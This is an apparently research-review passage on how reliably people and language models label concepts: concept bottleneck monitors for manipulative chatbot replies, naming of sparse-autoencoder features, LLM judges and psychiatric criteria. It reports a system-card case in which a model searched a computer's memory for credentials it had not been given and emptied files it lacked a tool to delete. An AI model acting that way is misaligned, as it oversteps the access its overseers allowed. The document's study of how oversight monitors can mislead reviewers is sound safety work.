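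This is probably because ChatGPT gave every photograph of a species the same labels, so the model could use them to identify the species even where they were wrong. Similarly, if a manipulation monitor's raters consistently treat warmth as manipulation, the monitor may reproduce the company's past decisions well while its "manipulation" score mostly measures warmth. Random-flip experiments therefore overstate how much a consistent error harms accuracy, and they provide little evidence of how much it distorts the meaning of the concepts.

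### Reducing the damage

Ordinary training looks for model weights that produce few errors. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which errors stay low even after the most harmful small change to those weights:

minimise over w: the largest loss(w + e), for any change e up to a fixed size

This should make a model less likely to memorise individual wrong labels. In tests by Park and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the birds from 74.3% to 79.0% with no labels flipped, from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. The gain was largest with no labels flipped, so the method looks more like a generally better way to train these models than a specific remedy for bad labels.

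Choosing which concepts to correct made a bigger difference. Park and colleagues first corrected the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. With 20% of labels flipped, correcting five concepts at random raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain ones raised it to 71.2%. Correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% with sharpness-aware training. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy reached only 12.4% with ten corrections and sharpness-aware training.

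These corrections were always right. When the researchers deliberately entered some wrong values, models trained on clean labels tolerated a few, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy. Reviewers are also more likely to make mistakes on some concepts than others. Collins and colleagues point out that people may struggle with the same concepts as the model, in which case asking a reviewer about the concept the model is least certain of is a poor use of their time.

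*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The standard loss treats every label as correct, while the paper's preference-based loss assumes only that the label is better than the model's own guess. At each step, the model draws a guess from its current probabilities. Training moves the prediction towards the label as usual if the guess differs from it, and otherwise changes nothing.

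Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the label. The average update is then proportional to:

standard loss: 1 − p

preference-based loss: (1 − p)²

The second update is never larger than the first, and Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels therefore move the model less far in the wrong direction. The proof is weaker support than it may seem, because it would also hold if a developer halved every update. When a wrong label contradicts a confident, correct prediction (p = 0.1), the update shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81.

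The experiments are better evidence. With no added noise, the new loss raised accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% on CUB and from 90.0% to 91.5% on AwA2. The researchers also tested a more realistic kind of noise on CUB, whose crowdworkers had rated their own certainty from 1 to 4. They flipped 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in the four groups, from most to least certain. With this noise, accuracy was 73.3% with the standard loss and 79.3% with the new one.

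Even with the standard loss, performance fell by only two points here, far less than in the tests by Park and colleagues. The difference is probably largely because Penaloza and colleagues trained g and f jointly, which lets a model make up for bad concept labels by changing what its concept scores represent.

### Corrections from people who are unsure

Collins and colleagues found that models trained only on labels that express no uncertainty perform poorly when people give uncertain corrections. They also showed how hard it is to find out what probability a person has in mind.

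CUB's crowdworkers expressed their certainty in words such as "guessing", "probably" and "definitely", but f needs a number. Collins and colleagues tried several values for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change the model's accuracy. The word also doesn't specify which alternatives the person is considering. Someone who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be sure it isn't rounded and be undecided only between dagger-shaped and pointed. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape could make the corrections much less useful.

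To collect probabilities directly, the researchers had 89 people label two birds each. For each of 28 groups of attributes, such as tail shape, people picked the options they thought plausible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 sets of these probabilities, called soft labels. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, but they tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and they often chose exactly 0 or 100. The researchers judged accuracy against the average labels for the species, which they don't consider definitive. A person who honestly answers "50%" because a wing is hidden can look inaccurate by this standard.

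Training on soft labels somewhat improved how models handled uncertain corrections. In one simulation, a model had to add up digits from images in which some digits blended into others. Uncertainty ranged from 0 (fully certain labels) to 1 (random labels). Models trained at 0.2 or 0.4 handled corrections at 0.4 and 0.6 better than models trained on certain labels, but too much uncertainty in training made models worse. On CUB-S, models trained on soft labels derived from the crowdworkers' certainty ratings recovered some of the accuracy lost to uncertain corrections, though some corrections still turned a right answer into a wrong one.

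Later work by Penaloza and colleagues suggests that the choice of loss also affects how well a model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. In one example, they covered a bird's white underparts in a photograph. A model trained with the standard loss then gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, which implies near certainty that they were not white. The model trained with the preference-based loss gave 0.53. They report the same tendency in their wider tests. In the bird tests, correcting concepts starting with the most uncertain improved the model's decisions more with the preference-based loss than with the standard loss.

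A soft label can also have two meanings. A value of 0.7 for "manipulates the user" may come from one rater who is 70% sure, or from ten raters, seven certain that it does and three certain that it doesn't. More information might resolve the single rater's doubt, but it may not bring the ten any closer to agreement. If a model is trained on a mixture of the two, the overseer sees a single number and can't tell whether it reflects doubt or disagreement. A labelling project can avoid this by storing each rater's stated probability separately from the share of raters who said yes.

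### A scorer whose concepts people have tested

Developers of concept bottleneck models rarely measure how well people agree on the concepts. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) did so in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* for AnalyticScore, a system that marks school pupils' short written answers. For each exam question, a language model first lists statements that appear in the answers, usually 15. If the question asks how pandas resemble koalas, one statement might be that both eat mainly one plant. A language model then labels each answer as containing a direct paraphrase of the statement, a partial paraphrase or none. A simple formula adds up a weight for each label and converts the total into a mark. A teacher who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the mark, which is the same as an intervention.

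Seven people, including two of the paper's authors, did the same labelling task on 50 pairs of answers and statements in each of three subject areas. Alpha was about 0.72 for science, 0.70 for informational texts and 0.68 for literature. The differences between subjects could easily be due to chance, because the paper's confidence intervals are less than 0.01 wide, which is implausibly narrow for 50 pairs.

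The researchers also compared AnalyticScore's labels with the majority vote of the seven people. For the small model they trained for the task, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.90 for science, 0.72 for informational texts and 0.81 for literature. These values can't be compared directly with the alphas, because taking a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual people's labels.

The model did much worse on "partial paraphrase" than it did overall. Its F1 score for that category was only about 0.2 in each subject, compared with more than 0.9 for "no paraphrase". Kim and colleagues attribute the low score to the category's ambiguity and its rarity in the human labels. This weakness matters because upgrading "partial" to "direct" is probably one of the most common corrections a teacher would want to make.

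The best version of AnalyticScore agreed with human marks at an average kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best system without interpretable concepts and 0.88 between two human markers. Relying on named concepts therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from ambiguous labels and how much from the simple formula.

### When concept scores carry other information

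AnalyticScore's formula receives one of three labels for each statement. Most concept bottleneck models pass on decimal scores, which allow more leakage. Leakage occurs when a score carries information about the decision that isn't part of the concept's meaning.

Suppose a monitor gives flattering replies a flattery score of 0.80, but raises it to 0.85 when the user has mentioned cancelling a subscription. If the chatbot manipulates such users more often, f can learn to treat 0.85 as a sign of manipulation. The monitor becomes more accurate, and could exceed the best accuracy possible from its named concepts alone. But a reviewer who reads the scores will see only that the reply was flattering, not that it was flagged because the user mentioned cancelling.

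Joint training encourages leakage because it adjusts the concept scores to improve the decision. In the random-flip tests by Park and colleagues, with 40% of labels wrong, the jointly trained bird model named the correct species 50.1% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the separately trained model. However, its concept accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 85.4%. On AwA2, the jointly trained model named 81.7% of the animals correctly with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. The scores had probably come to carry information that improved the decision but did not match the concepts they were named after. A developer who chose between the two bird models by decision accuracy would pick the jointly trained one, even though its concept scores were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

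Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues published their design. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used tools that trace a prediction back to parts of the input, and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Saralajew and colleagues have since measured leakage in more detail. They trained a standard concept bottleneck model on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, and it named 58.2% of species correctly, well above the 37.5% that a classifier could reach from the labels alone.

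The excess alone doesn't prove leakage, because a model can be more consistent than the people who labelled its training data, and it can detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore ran several more tests.

They first checked how well a simple classifier could name the species from the concept scores alone. For the standard model, it reached 57.2%, almost the model's own accuracy. After they rounded every score to yes or no, it still reached 52.1%. Rounding does not necessarily remove leakage, because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can also encode a species. The gap between the classifier's accuracy and the model's was larger for a concept embedding model, which gives f a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. The model reached 67.5%, while a classifier using only the scores reached 52.2%, so about 15 points of the model's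 accuracy depended on information that a user reading the scores would not see.

Another test, using the species labels, restricted what the concept predictor could see. With the whole image, a classifier could identify the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score had to come from a single patch 33 pixels wide, and to 16% with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing. But the restriction to 33-pixel patches removed far more information about the species than about the concepts, which suggests that much of the species information in the scores had come from elsewhere in the image.

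Even with small patches, the model trained on species labels based its scores for features of the body, wings and tail mostly on the head, which is the easiest part to identify a species by. Training on the labels for individual photographs reduced this considerably. The majority vote that Koh and colleagues used to clean up the labels therefore seems to have led models to ignore the features that the labels name.

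Finally, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. A user watching the scores would have seen almost no change, even though the model predicted a different species in 19.4% of these cases.

Some leakage may be worth having. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that it can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and they agree that developers shouldn't try to remove every source of extra accuracy. A company that only wants to catch as many manipulative replies as possible might reasonably accept leakage. It is a bigger problem if the company has to explain or correct the monitor's decisions. If a reviewer decides that a reply isn't flattering and changes its score from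 0.85 to 0, the correction also erases a warning about the subscription that the reviewer didn't know the score contained.

The company can adapt the blurring test to text by deleting the flattering sentences from a reply and running the monitor again. If the flattery score stays near 0.85, the monitor is measuring something other than flattery.

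## Checking the names given to a language model's internal features

The developer of a concept bottleneck model names its concepts before training, but the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model get their names afterwards. Madsen and colleagues built their concept library in a similar order. Software grouped the tags into clusters, and then a language model named each cluster.

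Someone who names a feature has to come up with a concept that fits a set of cases, unlike a rater, who decides which replies fit a given concept such as manipulation. Two people naming the same feature don't choose from a shared list, so kappa can't directly measure how well their names agree.

### How a feature gets its name

Naming usually takes three steps:

1. Collect texts on which the feature is active.
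2. Have a person or a language model read them and propose a short name.
3. Give the name to a scorer, usually another language model, and test whether it can predict where the feature is active in other texts.

Two namers can give a feature different names because they read different texts. One may see only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, while the other also sees weak activations. They can also notice different things in the same texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature that an automated system had named "references to coffee", although it activates on the letters "coff". Someone who read only texts about coffee would have no reason to doubt the name.

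People who name features also have to decide how specific to be. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that an expert had named by hand. The expert used only 235 different names and called 101 of the features "plural nouns". The expert's notes on some of these 101 were narrower, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts". Two people who wrote "plural nouns" for all 101 would agree perfectly, but nobody could tell from the name which feature they meant. The most common names in this collection all concern grammar, so names may overlap less in a more varied one.

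A feature's name can describe either what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model write. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged whether these two descriptions were equivalent, somewhat different or unrelated for each of 40 features. They chose the same answer for 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.576.

### A prediction test that a scorer can pass without reading the name

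In one common version of the third step, the scorer sees a short text with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 such tests of 500 features, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The software had cut most of the texts so that the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that didn't use the name, and gave the answer yes whenever the middle word was marked, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive examples, so guessing gives 0.5. The language models given the names scored 0.838.

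Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. If the marks on inactive examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. But a second rule, which scored 0.969, only counts the marked words, so their positions don't affect its score.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score is still weak evidence for a name when a rule that doesn't use the name can score higher. To address this, Chen cuts ordinary text at random places and repeats the test with the names shuffled between features. On 49 features, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right names and at 0.013 when it had the wrong ones. This suggests that the names carried some real information, but not much.

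Even a sound prediction test can't detect a name that is true but too broad. "Plural nouns" may predict one feature's activity well, but also that of a hundred others. McCann has proposed, but not yet run, a further test using pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature in question, and the other activates only a similar feature. The scorer has to say which text fits the name better, and a name that fits both equally would score about 0.5.

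### People and a machine naming the same concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts in their library. They sampled 100 concepts and listed each one's characteristic words, meaning words that are much more common in texts tagged with the concept than in text generally:

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's texts / frequency of the word in all texts

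Nine raters saw only these lists. They wrote 303 names, usually three per concept, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Raters gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of cases and a 1 or 2 in 17%.

Agreement on these ratings was moderate. The intraclass correlation was 0.43 for a single rater, or about 0.69 for the average of three raters by the Spearman-Brown formula. All the raters agreed on whether the words formed a concept in 53% of cases. Three raters who each said yes at random 55% of the time would all agree only about 26% of the time.

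These figures measure agreement on whether there was a concept to name, not on what to call it. The second phase gives some indirect evidence about the names. For 34 of the concepts, eight raters scored how well several names fitted the same list of words, without knowing where each name came from. Nobody scored a name they had written.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The machine's name for the concept | 3.98 |
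| A name written by another rater | 3.50 |
| The name of a concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| The name of a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The machine's names got a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the names people wrote. So more than a third of the time, a name that one person thought suitable didn't seem a good fit to another. The wrong names in the last two rows came from the same library, so raters weren't simply rewarding polished wording. Polished wording may still have helped the machine's names against the human ones.

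The machine's advantage was 0.22 points where raters had found the words least coherent and about 0.5 points elsewhere. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine was naming real patterns. If it had been inventing plausible names for noise, its advantage should have been about the same everywhere.

The study is good evidence that a language model can name a list of words at least as well as people can. It is weaker evidence about any particular concept, because the second phase covered only 34 of more than 33,000 concepts. Raters never saw the texts that the words came from, so they couldn't notice if a name fitted the words but not how the texts used them. The words also came from the training data, not from the finished model. To check the finished model, the researchers rely on an AI judge to rate whether the words that each concept promotes match its name.

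### Experts checking names one at a time and in pairs

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking the names, or explanations, that language models had written for 16,384 features of Google's Gemma-2-9b. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in the field each used it for about two hours. For each feature, they could see 20 example texts and three explanations, each from a different language model. They decided whether the explanations were good and, if not, whether the explanation or the feature was at fault. Each researcher judged about 90 to 100 features by hand, and a classifier then extended those judgements to the rest.

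One feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another was active only on "state", and its explanation, "references to 'state'", was accurate. One expert noticed only when comparing the two that the first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", for no reason related to meaning. A monitor built on a feature like this could have a similar gap. For example, a "deception" feature might miss deception about money because a second feature is active on those cases instead, and checking the first feature's examples would not reveal the gap.

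Another expert read the models' suggestions before the example texts. For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way. The other two experts looked for a pattern in the texts first and had no such reversals.

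Kim and colleagues conclude that tools should make people look at the evidence before they see suggestions. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but the advice takes little effort to follow. It also fits the earlier evidence that raters anchor on labels suggested by a model. Here, anchoring made the expert reject a good explanation, so it doesn't always make people too accepting.

Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts mostly disagreed about how strict to be when deciding whether an explanation was good or the feature had no coherent pattern. Only 33 features had hand judgements from more than one expert, so the kappas are very uncertain if they were calculated from those features.

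The classifier also magnified small differences between experts. One expert found three features whose explanations had missed a spelling pattern, and another found six. When the classifier extended their judgements, the totals rose to 70 and 1,187.

The study shows that human judgements were better than the classifier's guesses, but gives little evidence that three experts judge a feature better than one. On a reference set of 233 features, each expert's results had an F1 score of 0.37 to 0.41, averaged over the categories, while the group scored 0.62. Most of this gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgements, because the reference set contained only features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Each expert's judgements by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65 on their own, about the same as the group.

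### Language models as raters

People can't check every feature, so language models do most of the naming and scoring. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the naming and prediction steps for 30 features, and GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model scores was lower, at 0.74. If a feature is inactive on most texts, a high match rate may mostly reflect agreement on those easy cases.

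Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had seven language models rate 186 claims from 50 papers about features and other parts of models. Using the same written instructions and worked examples, the seven models rated how strong the evidence from each paper's method could be and how strong a claim the wording made. For example, saying that a feature "activates on" deceptive text only reports a correlation, while saying that it "represents the concept of deception" makes a much stronger claim about what goes on inside the model.

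The researchers set a threshold of 0.6 for alpha in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the models' answers about the strength of the evidence and 0.56 for their answers about the strength of the wording. Both confidence intervals include 0.6, so neither result is clearly above or below the threshold. All seven models gave the same answer for 70% of claims on the evidence question and 34% on the wording question.

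The models also differed in strictness. DeepSeek V3 flagged 34% of the claims as going beyond their evidence, while Mistral Large flagged 66%. The rate also varied with the set-up for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 42% with a fixed prompt, but 54% in an earlier interactive session in which it could look up papers and people reviewed some of its work. A paper that relies on one model could therefore report a very different rate if it used another model or prompt.

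Two Claude models agreed with each other on both questions more than any other pair did, possibly because they were trained similarly. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe agreement between models as a check on consistency, not a guarantee of validity.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured how often models make the same mistakes on a different task, choosing the better of two replies. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92% of the time, but pairs of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two of these models are both wrong on about 5% of items. A second model's agreement therefore lowers the chance that the first is wrong from about 8% to about 5%, whereas an independent judge's agreement would lower it to below 1%.

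So agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it appears. Getting the second opinion from another company's model doesn't seem to help, because errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between models from one company (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight models (0.07). But adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

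Nobody has shown that models' errors are this strongly correlated when they name features, but there is reason to expect some overlap. One model may read "coff" as coffee and name the feature accordingly, and a second model that reads it the same way may approve the name. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of the three explanations for each feature and also scored all three.

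### When changing a feature has an unexpected effect

A name that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. To find out, researchers amplify or suppress the feature while the model is writing, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) shows why checking these names matters to an overseer. The company used features with names related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns to find suspicious transcripts from the model's training. Software took the cases in which a feature was unusually active and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups of the remaining cases.

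In one transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The system card infers that the model internally represented its workaround as morally wrong. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the name is accurate. If the feature also responds to apologies or to botched work, its activity here is much weaker evidence for the conclusion.

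In another case, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it hadn't been given. A feature named "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Amplifying this feature often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse, though the feature's name might lead someone to expect more searching. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model went about the task by ordinary means.

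According to Anthropic, the feature carries both the idea of risky code and a negative attitude towards it. At low strength it can evoke the idea, and at high strength it triggers a refusal. The name isn't exactly wrong, but it doesn't make clear whether the feature reflects a tendency to write risky code or a recognition that code is risky, so two overseers could accept the same name and expect opposite effects.

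Testing a feature at only one strength can therefore mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a feature whose most typical texts suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", but the model produced a different kind of text when the researchers amplified the feature more strongly.

### A procedure for an overseer

A full check is practical only for the features that an overseer relies on. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues took about 50 seconds to judge whether one feature's explanations were good. At that speed, one person would need more than 220 hours to judge all 16,384 features once. A company that wants to use one feature to flag manipulative replies could check that feature's name in four steps.

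In independent naming, two or three people separately read texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly, and some that don't activate it. Each person writes a name for the feature and says what the name excludes, or says that there is no pattern. They see the machine-generated name only afterwards.

In a blind matching test, people who did not write the names see example texts for five similar features and choose which feature each name describes. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the score corrected for chance is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.5. The features need to be similar because people could use even a vague name to tell a feature for manipulation from one for cooking.

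To test a feature's name, two people use it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, without seeing its actual activations. The texts should include ordinary conversations cut at random places and some texts that activate only a similar feature. The company then repeats the test with another feature's name to see how much of the score depends on the name.

If people propose different names for a feature, the company can test the names on texts that fit only one of them. Suppose one person wrote "flattery" and another wrote "manipulation". The company can try sincere praise with no hidden aim, and a threat that contains no praise. If the feature is active on the praise and not on the threat, "flattery" is the better name. Raters who disagree about whether a reply is manipulative can't settle their disagreement this way, because they have no activation to measure.

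If the two people disagree about which new texts are manipulative, their predictions will score low even for a feature that tracks manipulation well. The company should therefore compare their predictions with each other before it concludes from a low score that the name is wrong.

Before changing the feature, the company writes down what should happen if the name is right, for example that the chatbot will pressure users more when the feature is amplified and less when it is suppressed. It then amplifies and suppresses the feature at several strengths, and also makes random changes of the same size. People compare the outputs without knowing which change produced each one.

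People can judge the effects of steering consistently, at least when they are told what to look for. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people who had a note describing a particular effect agreed on whether steering had produced it in 93% of 191 outputs (kappa 0.85). Raters without a note would probably agree less, but they would also be less likely to see an effect merely because they expected it.

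A feature that passes the prediction test but fails the last test can still be useful. The "unsafe and risky code" feature helped Anthropic see what was happening in a transcript, and a company could reasonably use a similar feature to choose which transcripts people should read. But the company shouldn't turn the feature up or down to correct the model until it has measured what each change does.

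## Redrafting a concept's definition

If raters disagree because a definition is vague, a clearer definition should help. Psychiatrists began rewriting their diagnostic definitions on this assumption around 1970, and they tried most of the changes that someone redrafting the definition of "manipulates the user" would consider.

### From descriptions to explicit criteria

The first two editions of the DSM, published in 1952 and 1968, described each disorder in general terms. *An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* notes that these editions gave no specific criteria and were open to interpretation. Some names also assumed a cause. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) explains that the 1952 term "schizophrenic reaction" implied a response to stress.

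In 1959, the psychiatrist Erwin Stengel reviewed existing classifications of mental disorders for the World Health Organization and called for explicit definitions that clinicians could use regardless of what they believed about the causes. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis published a set in 1972, known as the Feighner criteria after the paper's first author. Robert Spitzer expanded them into the Research Diagnostic Criteria later in the decade and based DSM-III (1980) on both.

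The definition of schizophrenia shows what changed:

| | DSM-II (1968) | Feighner criteria (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Disturbed thinking, mood and behaviour, sometimes with delusions or hallucinations that seem to protect the patient psychologically | Delusions, hallucinations, or speech so disordered that communication is difficult |
| Duration | Not stated | At least six months without a return to the patient's earlier level of functioning |
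| Mood disorders | The clinician judges whether disturbed thinking or disturbed mood dominates | No diagnosis if the patient has had enough depressive or manic symptoms for a mood disorder |
| Background | Not stated | At least three of five facts, such as being unmarried or falling ill before 40 |

According to *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, Eli Robins, who led the St Louis group with Samuel Guze, thought the course of the illness mattered much more than the kind of delusions a patient had. This explains the strict rule on duration. *The structure of mania* points out that the new criteria for mania, though explicit, gave priority to elevated or irritable mood because experts agreed on it, not because data supported it.

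The St Louis group also let clinicians record "undiagnosed psychiatric illness" when a patient fitted no definition, and found that this applied to as many as a third of their cases. Strict criteria can therefore raise agreement partly by leaving doubtful patients without a specific diagnosis.

### What each change does to agreement

Psychiatrists made six main kinds of change, and all of them have equivalents for chatbot replies:

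| Change | Psychiatric example | Example for a chatbot | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an inferred state with a visible sign | Drop the idea that delusions protect the patient | "Tells the user to avoid friends" instead of "wants to isolate the user" | Raters no longer have to guess at causes or motives |
| Require a count of signs | Five of nine symptoms of depression | Two of five listed tactics | Rises on clear cases and falls near the cut-off |
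| Set a duration | Six months of illness | The tactic appears in three separate turns | Rises if brief cases caused the disputes, but raters may disagree about when a sign began |
| Rank competing labels | Schizophrenia takes precedence over OCD | "Threat" takes precedence over "guilt" | Rises where two labels fit, provided raters follow the ranking |
| Merge neighbouring categories | Autism and Asperger's disorder | Guilt and shaming become "emotional pressure" | Disputes about the old boundary disappear |
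| Replace yes or no with a scale | Mild, moderate or severe alcohol use disorder | A score from 1 to 5 | Near misses earn partial credit, but disputes return at any cut-off |

Diagnosing by a count of symptoms can make raters agree more about clear cases and less about borderline ones. Suppose two clinicians each judge every symptom correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree about any one symptom 82% of the time. If the rule requires five of nine symptoms, they will agree on the diagnosis 96% of the time for a patient who has seven, but only 59% of the time for a patient who has exactly five. Before choosing a cut-off, a labelling team should check how many of its cases would fall close to it.

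Ranking categories discards information when a higher one rules out a lower one. In DSM-III, for example, a diagnosis of schizophrenia could rule out a lower-ranked disorder such as panic disorder. A large American survey showed how much information clinicians would lose this way, and the 1987 revision removed much of the ranking. Studies then found many more patients with several disorders at once.

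Removing the ranking created a new way to disagree. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier and colleagues describe a patient whom one clinician diagnoses with PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They agree only on PTSD. A team that lets raters apply several labels to a chatbot's reply can reduce this kind of disagreement by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label.

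Merging labels cannot lower raw agreement, because two raters who chose the same narrow label will also choose the same broad one. Kappa can still fall, because chance agreement rises too.

### Did the criteria make psychiatrists agree more?

Boberg and colleagues compare kappas from the older studies that Spitzer and Fleiss reanalysed in 1974, a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, and the DSM-III and DSM-5 field trials. The 1977 study used explicit criteria and structured interviews before DSM-III came out.

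| Diagnosis | Older studies | Helzer and colleagues | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I disorder | 0.41 (all mood disorders) | 0.82 | 0.83 (all mood disorders) | 0.56 |
| Depression | Included above | 0.55 | Included above | 0.28 |
| Anxiety (DSM-5: generalised anxiety only) | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

One interpretation is that the criteria failed, because agreement rose when Spitzer's team tested them but fell back to about its old level when others did. Boberg and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that refining criteria may not be enough to produce high agreement.

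The later tests may instead have been harder. Raters agreed poorly on depression under the stricter DSM-5 test design, even though its criteria had not changed. Regier and colleagues also measured agreement on generalised anxiety under both the DSM-IV criteria and the proposed new ones, and the rewording made little difference to kappa.

The second reading explains the low DSM-5 scores better, but it also weakens the evidence that DSM-III succeeded. Chmielewski and colleagues used the same definitions throughout and still found a gap of 0.33 between recordings and second interviews, which is larger than the rise for schizophrenia between the older studies and DSM-III. The table therefore can't show how much the criteria contributed. To find out, researchers would have had to assign clinicians at random to the old or new definitions and give both groups similar patients.

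The 1977 study suggests that explicit criteria can improve agreement among clinicians who apply them methodically, at least for mania and anxiety. Agreement on schizophrenia was the same as in the older studies.

Several merged categories did well in the DSM-5 trials. Major neurocognitive disorder, which replaced several dementia diagnoses, had a kappa of 0.78. Autism spectrum disorder had 0.69, and a merged category for distressing physical symptoms had 0.61. Alcohol use disorder, which combined abuse and dependence and added a severity scale, reached only 0.40. Regier and colleagues see broader and more graded categories as a model for future revisions. But they don't report how well the same clinicians would have agreed on the old categories, and dementia may be easy to recognise however its boundaries are drawn. PTSD also scored well, at 0.67, though its criteria changed only slightly.

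### Vague rules for AI models

AI developers write principles for how their models should behave, and often use other models to judge whether a reply follows them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two public datasets of human judgements used in safety training and found that such principles left raters too much discretion.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for weak points in model specs by having models write more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*). In one, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

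Three judge models then checked replies from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules. Where the answers differed most, the judges found by majority vote a problem with all five replies in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers were similar. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of flaws in the rules, and their examples include pairs of principles that no reply could satisfy at once. But some of the requests may have been harder to answer well.

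The judges also disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the replies, and o3 with 35.5%. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 judged the reply acceptable because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission broke the rule on factual accuracy. A sentence specifying whether leaving out a well-established theory counts as inaccuracy would settle this case. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the kappa doesn't measure agreement in ordinary use.

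In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two remedies from law. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether replies in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

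The first remedy was to tell every judge to interpret the rules by the same established legal principle, such as giving words their ordinary meaning or treating anything a list leaves out as deliberately excluded. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which for yes-or-no answers is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. On a rule about recognising a right to equality, entropy was 0.81 without guidance and between 0.55 and 0.79 with it, depending on the principle. On a rule about preferring human control, the best principle lowered entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but two others made no clear difference.

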